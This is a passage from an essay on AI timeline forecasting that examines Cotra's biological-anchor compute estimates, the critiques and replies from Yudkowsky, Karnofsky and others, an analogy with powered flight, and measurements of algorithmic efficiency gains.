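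Cotra asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, plus a few years of work on the problem. Each anchor is therefore an estimate of the compute needed given a particular state of knowledge.

| Anchor | How Cotra estimates the amount | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^27, or 10^28 after she discounts amounts companies could already afford |
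| Short horizon | A neural network that runs on about ten times as much compute as a brain, with a horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 |
| Genome | A model that runs on as much compute as the networks in the other rows but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 |
| Medium horizon | The short-horizon network, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3×10^34 |
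| Long horizon | The same network, with a horizon of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

She gives the three horizon anchors most of the weight. They start from a network that uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her figure for the brain. It has about 3×10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The amount of training depends on the horizon length, which Epoch AI defines as how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can be judged almost at once, but one learning a new profession might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether it was learning well.

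Cotra estimates the total as

training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the FLOP per second of human-speed thought, H is the horizon in seconds, and N is the number of examples. N grows with the number of parameters P, and in her worked example it is 1,700 × P^0.8.

That example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumes a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second of thought. The formula gives 6.5×10^10 examples. If each example is an hour of play, the total is

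10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5×10^10 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP,

which she priced at $200 million in 2020.

For the much larger network in the horizon anchors, the same formula gives about 6.5×10^14 examples. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so it rises from around 6.5×10^30 FLOP for a horizon of one second to 2×10^38 FLOP for a horizon of one year. The medians in the table combine a wide range for every input, and they are lower than the results the formula gives with single values. At 32 seconds, the middle of the short-horizon range, the formula gives 2×10^32 FLOP, about 20 times the table's median.

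She expected long horizons because transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. The standard training method needs far more examples than a person, and she doubted that researchers could design a much better one by hand. They could instead train a model to be a good learner. Evolution did something like this, and each comparison of how well two animals had learned took a generation, which lasted months or years.

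People can shorten the horizon by rewarding a model for steps that they expect to help later, much as a teacher can approve of a child's homework without waiting to see how the child's career turns out. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's Dota program beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

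Most tasks mix skills with different horizons, and total training compute depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra tries ten horizons, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last. She gives a fixed share of the examples to the shortest horizon, then the same share of what is left to the next, and so on. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody knows the right share. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of her analysis. Some of them expected the important tasks to have short horizons.

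Progress since 2020 fits the lower compute estimates better. Models trained largely to predict the next word can do a great deal of useful work, as Cotra had said short-horizon training might allow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her with foreseeing the gains from scale but says her forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. Still, the usefulness of these models doesn't show that short-horizon training is enough to reach the whole milestone.

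### The evolutionary search

The evolution anchor is meant to cover the case in which engineers know very little about how minds work. Cotra's calculation takes three steps. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She assumes that at any moment about 10^21 animals were alive, and that the typical one was like a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses, whose nervous system does about 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying these gives

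10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Including large brains would hardly change the total. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7×10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and humans did not exist for most of the period.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* leaves out the worms and counts the lifetimes of human-sized brains. A million generations of a billion individuals, a rough stand-in for the evolution of mammals, give a range of 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP. Multiplying the stated inputs gives 10^39, and the higher figures allow for brains that compute more than expected or engineers who do worse than nature. A much shorter search, with a thousand generations of ten thousand individuals, takes 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP. The choice of starting point therefore changes the answer by eight orders of magnitude, and a later start assumes that engineers can already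 build whatever existed by then.

Both calculations count what happens in brains and leave out the world the brains lived in. Natural selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, so *Examining Evolution* argues that there is no reason to single out neurons. A heart that fails or a change in the weather affects which genes survive just as much as a thought does. The essay proposes counting atoms instead, at one calculation per atom per second. With 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, 10^16 seconds of evolution comes to 10^60 FLOP. (The essay prints 10^70, which doesn't follow from its inputs.)

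Cotra answers that the environment probably needs little computation compared with the model. Supplying text, code and images takes almost none. Even in video games, running the game takes about as much computation as running the AI that plays it, and she sees no reason for computing needs to grow faster for environments than for models. She expects this to hold for richer simulated worlds too, though she isn't confident.

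If simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating the neurons, the total would only double, which is trivial for an estimate this uncertain. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10^25 FLOP/s would provide 2×10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, enough for fairly detailed physics of the kind used in games. Shared among 10^21 worms, it would provide only 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm's soil, food and neighbours. Cotra's answer works if a crude simulated world is enough to produce intelligence, but we can't learn that from the history of life, because evolution never ran in such a world.

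Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that would suffice and made little progress. They also objected that once forecasters guess how simple the world could be, the estimate no longer rests on what evolution actually used, which was the reason for using evolution.

It is also unknown which level of detail inside the animal evolution depended on. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents in a neuron, take about 240 times as much computation as the simplest models of a firing neuron. Simulating the chemistry of each cell would take far more.

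Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid the choice by counting energy and converting it into FLOP at the rate a brain or a human body achieves. They got 6×10^40 and 2×10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. But the agreement depends heavily on which energy they counted. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7×10^17 watts, and if brains had used all of it for 10^16 seconds, they would have done nearly 10^47 FLOP.

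Evolution may also have been lucky. Suppose intelligent life develops on only one in a million planets where animals have neurons. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on one of those planets, so they can't tell from their own history how rare it is. Engineers who reran the process would need about a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil that such selection effects could raise the compute needed by up to six orders of magnitude.

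Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed the problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Some of the best evidence against extreme luck is that octopuses and crows both became good at solving problems, although their last common ancestor was a simple creature that lived over 500 million years ago. If evolution got that far at least twice on one planet, those steps can't be extraordinarily improbable. This evidence doesn't cover the final step to human abilities, which happened only once. How far to correct for luck also depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence, some of which support the view that intelligence evolves easily.

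Other considerations make 10^41 look too high. Cotra notes that the number of worms in the world reflects how much food there is for them, and that a search for intelligence wouldn't need nearly so many. Survival is also a noisy test, since a clever animal can die in a flood, whereas engineers could test for the abilities they want. Machine learning can also use each example to work out which way to adjust every parameter, while natural selection only determines which animals leave offspring. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. She still left the estimate at 10^41, calling this "an easy fudge" to offset whatever she might have left out.

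More compute would not remove the difficulty of setting up the search. In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin says that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs to search through, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. She doesn't expect building the environment to be a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality. The range of designs seems harder, because natural selection worked on genomes that could grow into a working animal after small random changes, and engineers would have to invent something comparable. Selection must also favour intelligence, which evolution on Earth did in only a few lineages. Nematodes have thrived for hundreds of millions of years without it, so a simulation could use 10^41 FLOP and still not produce intelligent animals.

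### Why existence is safer than any figure

None of these objections undermines the claim that a sufficient amount exists. Even if evolution was lucky, it did produce a brain that learns in a few decades. Even if a simulation has to follow every atom, the amount required, 10^60, is finite. Rejecting the claim requires arguing, as Penrose does, that no computer can do what a brain does.

Any particular figure is much less secure. The 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime is the better supported of the two training totals, because neuroscientists can study brains directly, but it is sufficient only for engineers who know what a newborn brain contains. The evolution figure requires less knowledge about minds, but published estimates run from 10^31 to 10^60 FLOP, depending on where the search starts and how much of the world it includes. An amount at the high end could be sufficient and still have no practical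 use. Even at the Landauer minimum, with a thousand bits erased per FLOP, 10^60 FLOP would take all the energy the Sun gives off in about 240 million years.

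## Does having enough computing power imply a latest date?

Suppose some amount of compute would be enough for AI that does nearly all human intellectual work, and a leading project will be able to afford that much compute by year Y. Many forecasters conclude that such AI will probably exist by Y, reasoning that someone could build it by then with a wasteful method if nobody had found a better one.

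Cotra's 2020 report contains the most careful version of this argument. Her model estimates the cost of a single route, training one huge neural network, but she knew that the first transformative AI might come from something quite different. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes her argument that once this route is affordable, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by it or by a cheaper one. Her probabilities would then be too low, because they count only one way of succeeding.

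### What affordability leaves out

If T₁, T₂ and so on are the dates on which the various routes would succeed, the milestone arrives on the earliest of them:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …) ≤ T₁

This holds whatever the routes are. But Cotra's model estimates A₁, the date on which a project could pay for the compute her route needs, rather than T₁, the date on which that route succeeds. Nobody can succeed by that route before paying for the compute, so A₁ ≤ T₁. T and A₁ therefore both come no later than T₁, but this doesn't determine which of them comes first.

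A forecaster who treats A₁ as a latest date has to believe that T₁ would follow soon after it. For that to happen, the assumed architecture has to work at the assumed scale, and someone has to have learned how to train it. Data, training environments, money and official permission have to be available, and a project that has all of these has to make the attempt. Cotra herself thought that transformative AI might be more likely to come from many interacting systems than from one enormous training run.

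Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) and criticised forecasters for skipping the premises that connect computing power to AI. They argued that people can schedule work fairly well when it mostly takes effort, but not when it needs new insight. A forecast that goes straight from Moore's Law to AI treats work that needs insight as if it mostly took effort.

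Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, parodies the same mistake. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he assumes a spaceship must be as long as the Moon is wide, which he takes to be about 350 kilometres (Alexander allows him a tenfold error). The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ship lengths double every 18 years. He needs 10.8 doublings, so he predicts the first spaceship in 2052, which is also Cotra's median year for transformative AI.

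Compute is clearly relevant to AI in a way that length isn't relevant to reaching space. Alexander also replies on Cotra's behalf that, with enough compute, engineers who understood almost nothing could rerun evolution. Learning how to build AI would then amount to reducing the compute needed for something already possible, and her model includes a term for that reduction. The reply is fair if engineers really could rerun evolution, but setting up the search would take knowledge that compute doesn't supply.

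Cotra did allow for some of the missing premises. She expected her model to give too high a probability for an early year such as 2025, because a few years isn't long to assemble datasets, test a system's robustness and satisfy regulators. She expected it to give too low a probability for a late year such as 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different route. She couldn't tell which error was larger, so she treated the results as a rough central estimate. They gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

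Readers of Karnofsky's *Reply* argued about whether that allowance for data was big enough. One pointed out that it was lucky that a huge amount of text already existed for GPT-3 to predict, and that nobody knows what data would teach a machine to do everything people do. Another answered that companies can buy data, since one that spends $10 billion on compute for a training run could spend a tenth as much to hire 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years to write examples and build training environments.

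Hiring people to produce training data would work for tasks they can demonstrate or mark quickly. Hiring more people wouldn't shorten the wait for feedback on a long-term task such as running a company, so a lack of data could still delay a project if AI has to train on such tasks directly.

### The brain's 20 watts

Yudkowsky's main objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is that methods use the same resource so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much another needs. He gives energy as an example. If the argument worked for compute, a forecaster could equally well predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Engineers passed that mark with the first electronic computers, such as ENIAC, which was completed in 1945 and drew about 150 kilowatts.

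Yudkowsky acknowledges that neurons and transistors use energy differently, and says that brains and AI systems will use computation just as differently. He argues that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either one computes, and that this ignorance doesn't justify the comparison.

Karnofsky replies that he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if energy met several conditions, which he thinks compute meets but energy doesn't. He would want a measure of power that excluded waste, and AI performance would have to rise systematically with that measure. AI systems would have to be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power for the first time just as they were starting to succeed at vision and speech. They would also need to have shown roughly insect-like abilities when they used roughly as much power as an insect.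 Finally, there would have to be no better measure available.

The condition about insects is the weakest. Cotra judged DeepMind's StarCraft program about as impressive as a honeybee, which has similar computing power, and Alexander asks what the two are supposed to be equally impressive at. Yudkowsky's dialogue raises a similar problem for Moravec. If having as much computing power as an animal made it easy to match the animal's abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to the vision and agility of spiders.

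The condition about performance is much better supported. Researchers have measured how AI improves with compute across many orders of magnitude, and nobody has found anything comparable for watts. This answers the objection that any argument from compute would work equally well for energy. But the evidence comes only from AI systems. It supports the prediction that more compute will make AI better, but it doesn't show how much better AI has to become, or that AI will be good enough once it has as much compute as the brain.

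In the comments on the *Reply*, AI safety researcher Adam Shimi described evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs. He argued that anyone who predicts one path from the other must first show that they are connected. Karnofsky answered that a large difference between two processes doesn't refute the guess that the second will need no more compute than the first. His reason for the guess is that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

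Karnofsky gives a good reason to think that engineers will eventually need less computation than the evolutionary total. But a latest date depends on when they will know enough to need less, and his reason is little help in estimating that.

### Whether the assumed architecture works

A project could have all the compute in Cotra's estimate and still fail because the network stops improving. In December 2021, Yudkowsky thought this would probably happen if someone scaled up the exact GPT architecture to Cotra's brain-sized network and trained it with the methods of the day. He guessed that the network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, would level off not far beyond the level of GPT-3. He expected the network to behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better", although GPT-4 didn't exist yet.

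OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's final loss was close to what it had extrapolated from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so the loss curve hadn't levelled off by then. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4. Yudkowsky's guess was badly wrong if read as a forecast of where language models would stall.

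But much of the later improvement came from changes in training, and his guess assumed the training methods of 2021. For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model already trained to predict text and trained it further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, with no change in architecture.

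Architectures have changed too. Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each word, as an example of a modest advance that could make Cotra's numbers wrong if it worked. He didn't expect it to work, but many leading models now use it, including DeepSeek's.

Nobody has tested the guess as he stated it, because nobody has trained a network with 3×10^14 parameters purely to predict the next word. Later developments fit Karnofsky's position better. He didn't believe the exact GPT architecture would be enough, but he thought "something not too far off" was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. Researchers have kept improving the approach with changes they found within a few years. The milestone hasn't been reached, though, so the next obstacle could still need a much bigger change.

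### Whether ideas follow compute

The inference is strongest if researchers reliably find new ideas soon after the compute to use them becomes available. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Open Philanthropy, defended a similar view in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that compute for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. More compute also helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments and try methods that only work at scale. Alexander sums up the view as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear".

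Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, asked how this could be true when old methods clearly can't take advantage of new hardware. Running Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, on a bigger computer would not make it rival GPT-3. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that each method has a range in which more compute helps, and that improvement slows sharply beyond it. In his model, a new method mainly extends the range, so performance can keep rising with compute as it did before.

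Kosoy noted that Xu's model would justify using the brain's compute as an upper bound, provided that researchers always find a suitable method quickly and evolution had no access to methods they can't find. She was suspicious of another assumption the model needs, that performance follows one smooth curve across very different methods.

Yudkowsky uses the Netflix Prize to illustrate the period between one method and the next. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict its customers' film ratings. The leading entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. A modern engineer would expect the team to train one much larger model instead, but nobody then had a standard way to get much better results by using far more compute on one model. Deep neural networks became that method about five years later. Their main training technique, backpropagation, had been well known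 since 1986, but researchers needed faster chips and more data to show what it could do.

That history supports Shulman's view over periods of decades, since a five-year delay hardly matters to a forecast for 2060. But it includes only ideas that researchers found. If AI needs an idea that they could have used since 1990 and still haven't found, that idea wouldn't appear in the history.

The standard example of the inference failing, Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by about 2010, is disputed. Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky misreads Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted its projection that a computer with human-like power would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Others pointed to a passage that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. On that reading, Moravec expected about two decades to pass between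 the first sufficiently powerful computer and the AI, while the hardware became cheap enough for ordinary researchers to experiment with, and his forecast hasn't failed yet.

### Karnofsky's loose bounds

Karnofsky accepts most of the objections to Cotra's method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that her report treats compute as the only major blocker, although compute probably isn't the only one. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, bringing in money, data and attention, until some combination of them can automate enough of science to transform the world. He doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error.

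He still thinks her estimates limit which probabilities are reasonable. For each of three years, he gives his own probability that transformative AI will have arrived by then, and the range of probabilities outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning.

| By the end of | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
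| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Cotra estimates that by 2060 a project could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks where a single attempt takes an enormous amount of computation. Researchers would also have had about 40 years to invent better algorithms and collect data. By 2100 a project could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have done. Holden Karnofsky finds the scenarios for 2036 plausible, but each needs several uncertain things to go right, and 15 years might not be long enough to assemble the training data.

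For these reasons, he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65% that it arrives by then, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof.

Karnofsky's estimate of two in three by 2100 is only about 13 percentage points below the result of Cotra's model, which mostly concerns affordability. That small difference has to account for every missing premise, even after the chance of success by a cheaper route is added back. The estimate reflects a reasonable judgement about what a large, well-funded field can do in 80 years, but it depends on that judgement as much as on the compute. Someone who thinks AI is missing an important idea, as physics was missing nuclear fusion in Kelvin's day, could accept all of Cotra's figures and choose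 one in three.

Yudkowsky also distrusts Cotra's median because it fits a half-joking law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that every AI forecast puts the event 30 years away. Her 2020 report put it 32 years away. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, fitted a line to a collection of past predictions and found that the law was a poor match. It matched better once he removed predicted dates after 2100, and the remaining predictions put the event a median of 25 years away. Karnofsky answers that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, "a few decades" was a good prediction to make in 1988, at least compared with the common view that it was nowhere close. But people who say "a few decades" in every decade will eventually be right too, so a correct prediction wouldn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

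### Too late, yet no upper bound

Yudkowsky makes two claims about Cotra's dates that seem to conflict. He says they are predictably too late, because researchers will find methods that need less computing power than the one she bases her dates on. He also denies that they give even a soft upper bound, a date after which the absence of AI would be surprising, because the method she assumes may not work.

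In his dialogue, a character who represents Open Philanthropy asks him to choose between two positions. If Cotra's route would work with roughly the compute she estimates, her dates are a soft upper bound, and methods that need less compute make them too late. If it wouldn't work, people's ignorance of how to build AI might mean they need more compute than she allows for, and her dates could be too early or too late.

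Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that." He now says that we can learn very little from her calculation about when AI will arrive and, separately, that his own view of AI, which he reached on other grounds, implies an earlier date than hers.

The revised position is consistent. A forecaster could give a 60% chance that some new method will reach the milestone by 2040, and a 40% chance that the necessary idea won't come until after 2100. This forecaster would think Cotra's median of 2052 is probably too late. But they would also see a 40% chance that AI will still be at least 48 years away in 2052, which makes that date a poor upper bound. However, they would need a basis other than Cotra's calculation for the 60%.

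Yudkowsky originally called Cotra's dates too late, arguing that the compute required can only fall as knowledge grows. This doesn't establish a latest date. The requirement can fall for decades and still be far above her estimate if it started high enough, or if no known method works at any scale. Yudkowsky's own view of Moravec's forecast illustrates this. He thinks Moravec overestimated the compute that a well-designed mind would need, but still predicted a date that was much too early.

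Yudkowsky offers another argument to readers who insist on biological comparisons. In 1960, he suggests, researchers with unlimited computing power would have had to rerun evolution to get AI quickly. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step, has brought the estimate about ten orders of magnitude closer to the computing power needed to run a single brain, so future discoveries should bring it closer still. He calls this "nothing but a clever argument", and it relies on an assumption he rejects, that the computing power estimated today is enough for today's methods. Alexander notes that the history of forecasting also counts against Yudkowsky here, since forecasters such as Moravec went wrong by expecting AI too soon.

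Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disagreed with Yudkowsky in the comments on his dialogue and thought the Open Philanthropy character was "totally right". He considered Cotra's long-horizon estimate a soft upper bound, and probably her medium-horizon estimate too, which is why he thought her median was too late. He added that her framework already does what Yudkowsky recommends, because it spreads probability between the amount of computation in a human lifetime and the amount in evolution, and shifts it towards lower amounts as methods improve. But he thought her rate of improvement, which halves the requirement every two to three years, left out the larger discoveries that come about once a decade.

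Shimi replied that Kokotajlo had missed Yudkowsky's point. Yudkowsky complains that nobody has evidence for the step from compute to AI, because having such evidence would mean more or less knowing how to build AI. Kokotajlo answered that people need probabilities anyway, for example to decide whether to go to graduate school. He said anyone who distrusts Cotra's anchors can replace them with their own probabilities for how much compute AI will take. Shimi objected that those probabilities still need some basis.

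Kokotajlo and Shimi were answering different questions, and both are right. People who have to make decisions can't avoid having some view of how much computing power the milestone requires, as Kokotajlo says, and Cotra's framework keeps that view consistent with what is known about supply. But the framework doesn't make the view any better informed, which is Shimi's point. It can turn a belief about the requirement into a date, though a latest date is only as reliable as the belief that some method will work by then.

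### Powered flight

Kokotajlo has also used powered flight as a precedent. He compared the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines with that of bird muscle and found that powered flight came at about the time engines caught up. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how buzzards soar without flapping, while an optimist could have ignored these gaps and watched only the engines' power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo concluded that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it. He calls this weak evidence about AI.

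The engine in Wilbur and Orville Wright's Flyer of December 1903 produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 82 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better one, which produced 52 horsepower and weighed 94 kilograms, or about 415 watts per kilogram. But his aircraft crashed into the Potomac on both launches that autumn and winter, the second nine days before the Wrights flew.

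Comparing engines alone favours Langley's, so it is fairer to divide power by the weight of the whole machine, with its crew.

| Machine | Power | Watts per kg of total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiram Maxim's steam machine, 1894 | 360 horsepower | 74 | Lifted off its test track, broke a guard rail and never flew freely |
| Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | 52 horsepower | 115 | Crashed at launch twice |
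| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 12 horsepower | 26 | Flew under control |
| Gossamer Condor, 1977 | About 0.35 horsepower, from a cyclist | About 3 | Flew a figure of eight more than a kilometre long |

Nine years before the Wrights flew, Maxim had nearly three times their power per kilogram, but he had no way to control his machine in free flight. Langley had over four times their power per kilogram, but his airframe was weak and his controls were crude.

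The Wrights spent most of their effort on these other problems. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, a forum essay on the analogy with AI, describes how they studied birds, used simple models of lift, and tested their ideas in wind tunnels and gliders before they built the aeroplane. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published data. They built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes, and replaced the published data with their own. In 1902 they made hundreds of flights in a new glider and learned to turn it by twisting the wings and moving the rudder together. They looked for an engine only after this, and asked manufacturers for just eight horsepower.

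Kokotajlo can reply that better engines would have made much of this work unnecessary, and there is some evidence for that. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in a clumsy aircraft with a 50-horsepower engine, and several other Europeans were flying by 1908. Without the Wrights, someone would probably still have flown within a few years of 1903, so the engine argument is right about the decade.

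Extra power couldn't replace an understanding of control, however. To show how easy flight would become with an engine a hundred times better, Kokotajlo imagined a simple craft with rotors at the top and its weight hung low. He expected this design to keep the craft upright, but later added a note that he was wrong. Hanging the weight low doesn't stabilise such a craft, so somebody still has to work out how to balance it.

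The precedent is also easier to interpret in hindsight. Kokotajlo chose power-to-weight as the deciding quantity before he collected his data, but he already knew that aeroplanes had flown and roughly how. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to decide what ratio counted as enough. If they had chosen enough power for a machine to lift its own weight, they would have been nine years early, because Maxim's machine could do that in 1894. Using the ratio for bird muscle gives a better date, but flight is possible with less. The Gossamer Condor flew on human muscle, which is much weaker for its weight than a bird's, and used about a tenth of the Wright Flyer's power per kilogram.

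## How new methods change the amount required

The Gossamer Condor could fly on so little power because its designers knew how to build an enormous and very light wing. AI researchers likewise find ways to get a given result with less compute, so a forecaster has to estimate how fast the compute required falls as well as how fast the supply grows.

Suppose better methods divide the requirement by a every year while supply multiplies by g. The crossing then comes after

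T = log(R₀ / S₀) / (log g + log a) years,

where R₀ is what the milestone would take with today's methods. In the earlier example, supply growing 5x a year took 13.3 years to reach a fixed requirement of 10^36 FLOP. If the requirement also halves every year, the wait is 9.3 years. The hard part is estimating a.

### Measuring the fall

Researchers can't observe how much compute an unreached milestone requires, so they choose a result already achieved, such as a test score, and record how much compute each later method needs to match it.

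In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how the compute needed to match a fixed result in image recognition changed over time. The result was the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. For 79.1% of test photographs, the correct label was among its five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each matched that score, then calculated the compute used by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images the network had processed in training. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months, which is a fall by a factor of roughly 1.7 per year.

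AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. The choice of which result to match can matter far more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the measured rate could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a difficult one. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. Hernandez and Brown got nearly the same halving time, 17 months, when they tried a higher score, but in machine translation they found a 61x reduction in compute over three years.

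For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a curve to results from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with a scaling law, which predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of text D it learned from:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters (N) and extra training text (D). They multiplied N and D by constant factors for each year of progress, choosing the factors that best explain why newer models make fewer errors than older ones of the same size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two factors gives the yearly gain in compute efficiency. They found that the compute required for the same performance halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor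 of 2.7 each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 each year.

That estimate covers only pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale, so it also includes gains from later stages of training. Its main estimate is about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. A more direct check, which looks for models that match older ones with less compute, gave results from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. The paper calls this check "quite unreliable". One reason is that the two models may be only weeks apart. If a model matches one from a month earlier with a fifth of the compute, compounding that gain over a year gives a 5^12, or 244-million-fold, improvement.

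The highest figures come from fitting a trend line, for each score on an index of benchmarks, to the models that reached it with the least training compute. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x on a weighted average of the lines. These figures measure how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with models trained with more, which is easier than reaching a score first. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, or aim its training at tests that everyone now uses. Many recent models also do more computation while answering, which doesn't count as training compute. The first developer to reach a milestone has no model to copy from that has already reached it, so a forecaster shouldn't use 16x or 60x to predict when that will happen.

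The table shows what each rate would do to the example if it applied to the milestone.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Years until supply meets a requirement of 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 1x | None | 13.3 |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7x | 16 months | 10.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 2.7x | 8.4 months | 8.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 4.6 months | 6.3 |
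| Catch-up, median | 16x | 3 months | 4.9 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60x | 2 months | 3.8 |

Some published rates agree much better than this, but the agreement is partly accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The third comes from the falling price of using open models, corrected for cheaper hardware. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so the three rates don't all describe the same quantity.

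### What effective compute assumes

Forecasters often combine growth in the supply of compute and improvements in methods into a single number, effective compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000x between 2012 and 2018, and that methods became 25x more efficient over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They explain the number by imagining that someone in 2012 had scaled up that year's models to match 2018 abilities, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

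The calculation therefore assumes that the old method, given enough compute, would have reached the same result. If it would have stopped improving before then, no amount of compute could substitute for the new idea, and the multiplier doesn't exist.

Even when the old method would succeed, the factor by which a new method reduces the work can depend on the size of the job. A simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. Quicksort takes about n × log₂ n steps, so it needs about 100 times fewer for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

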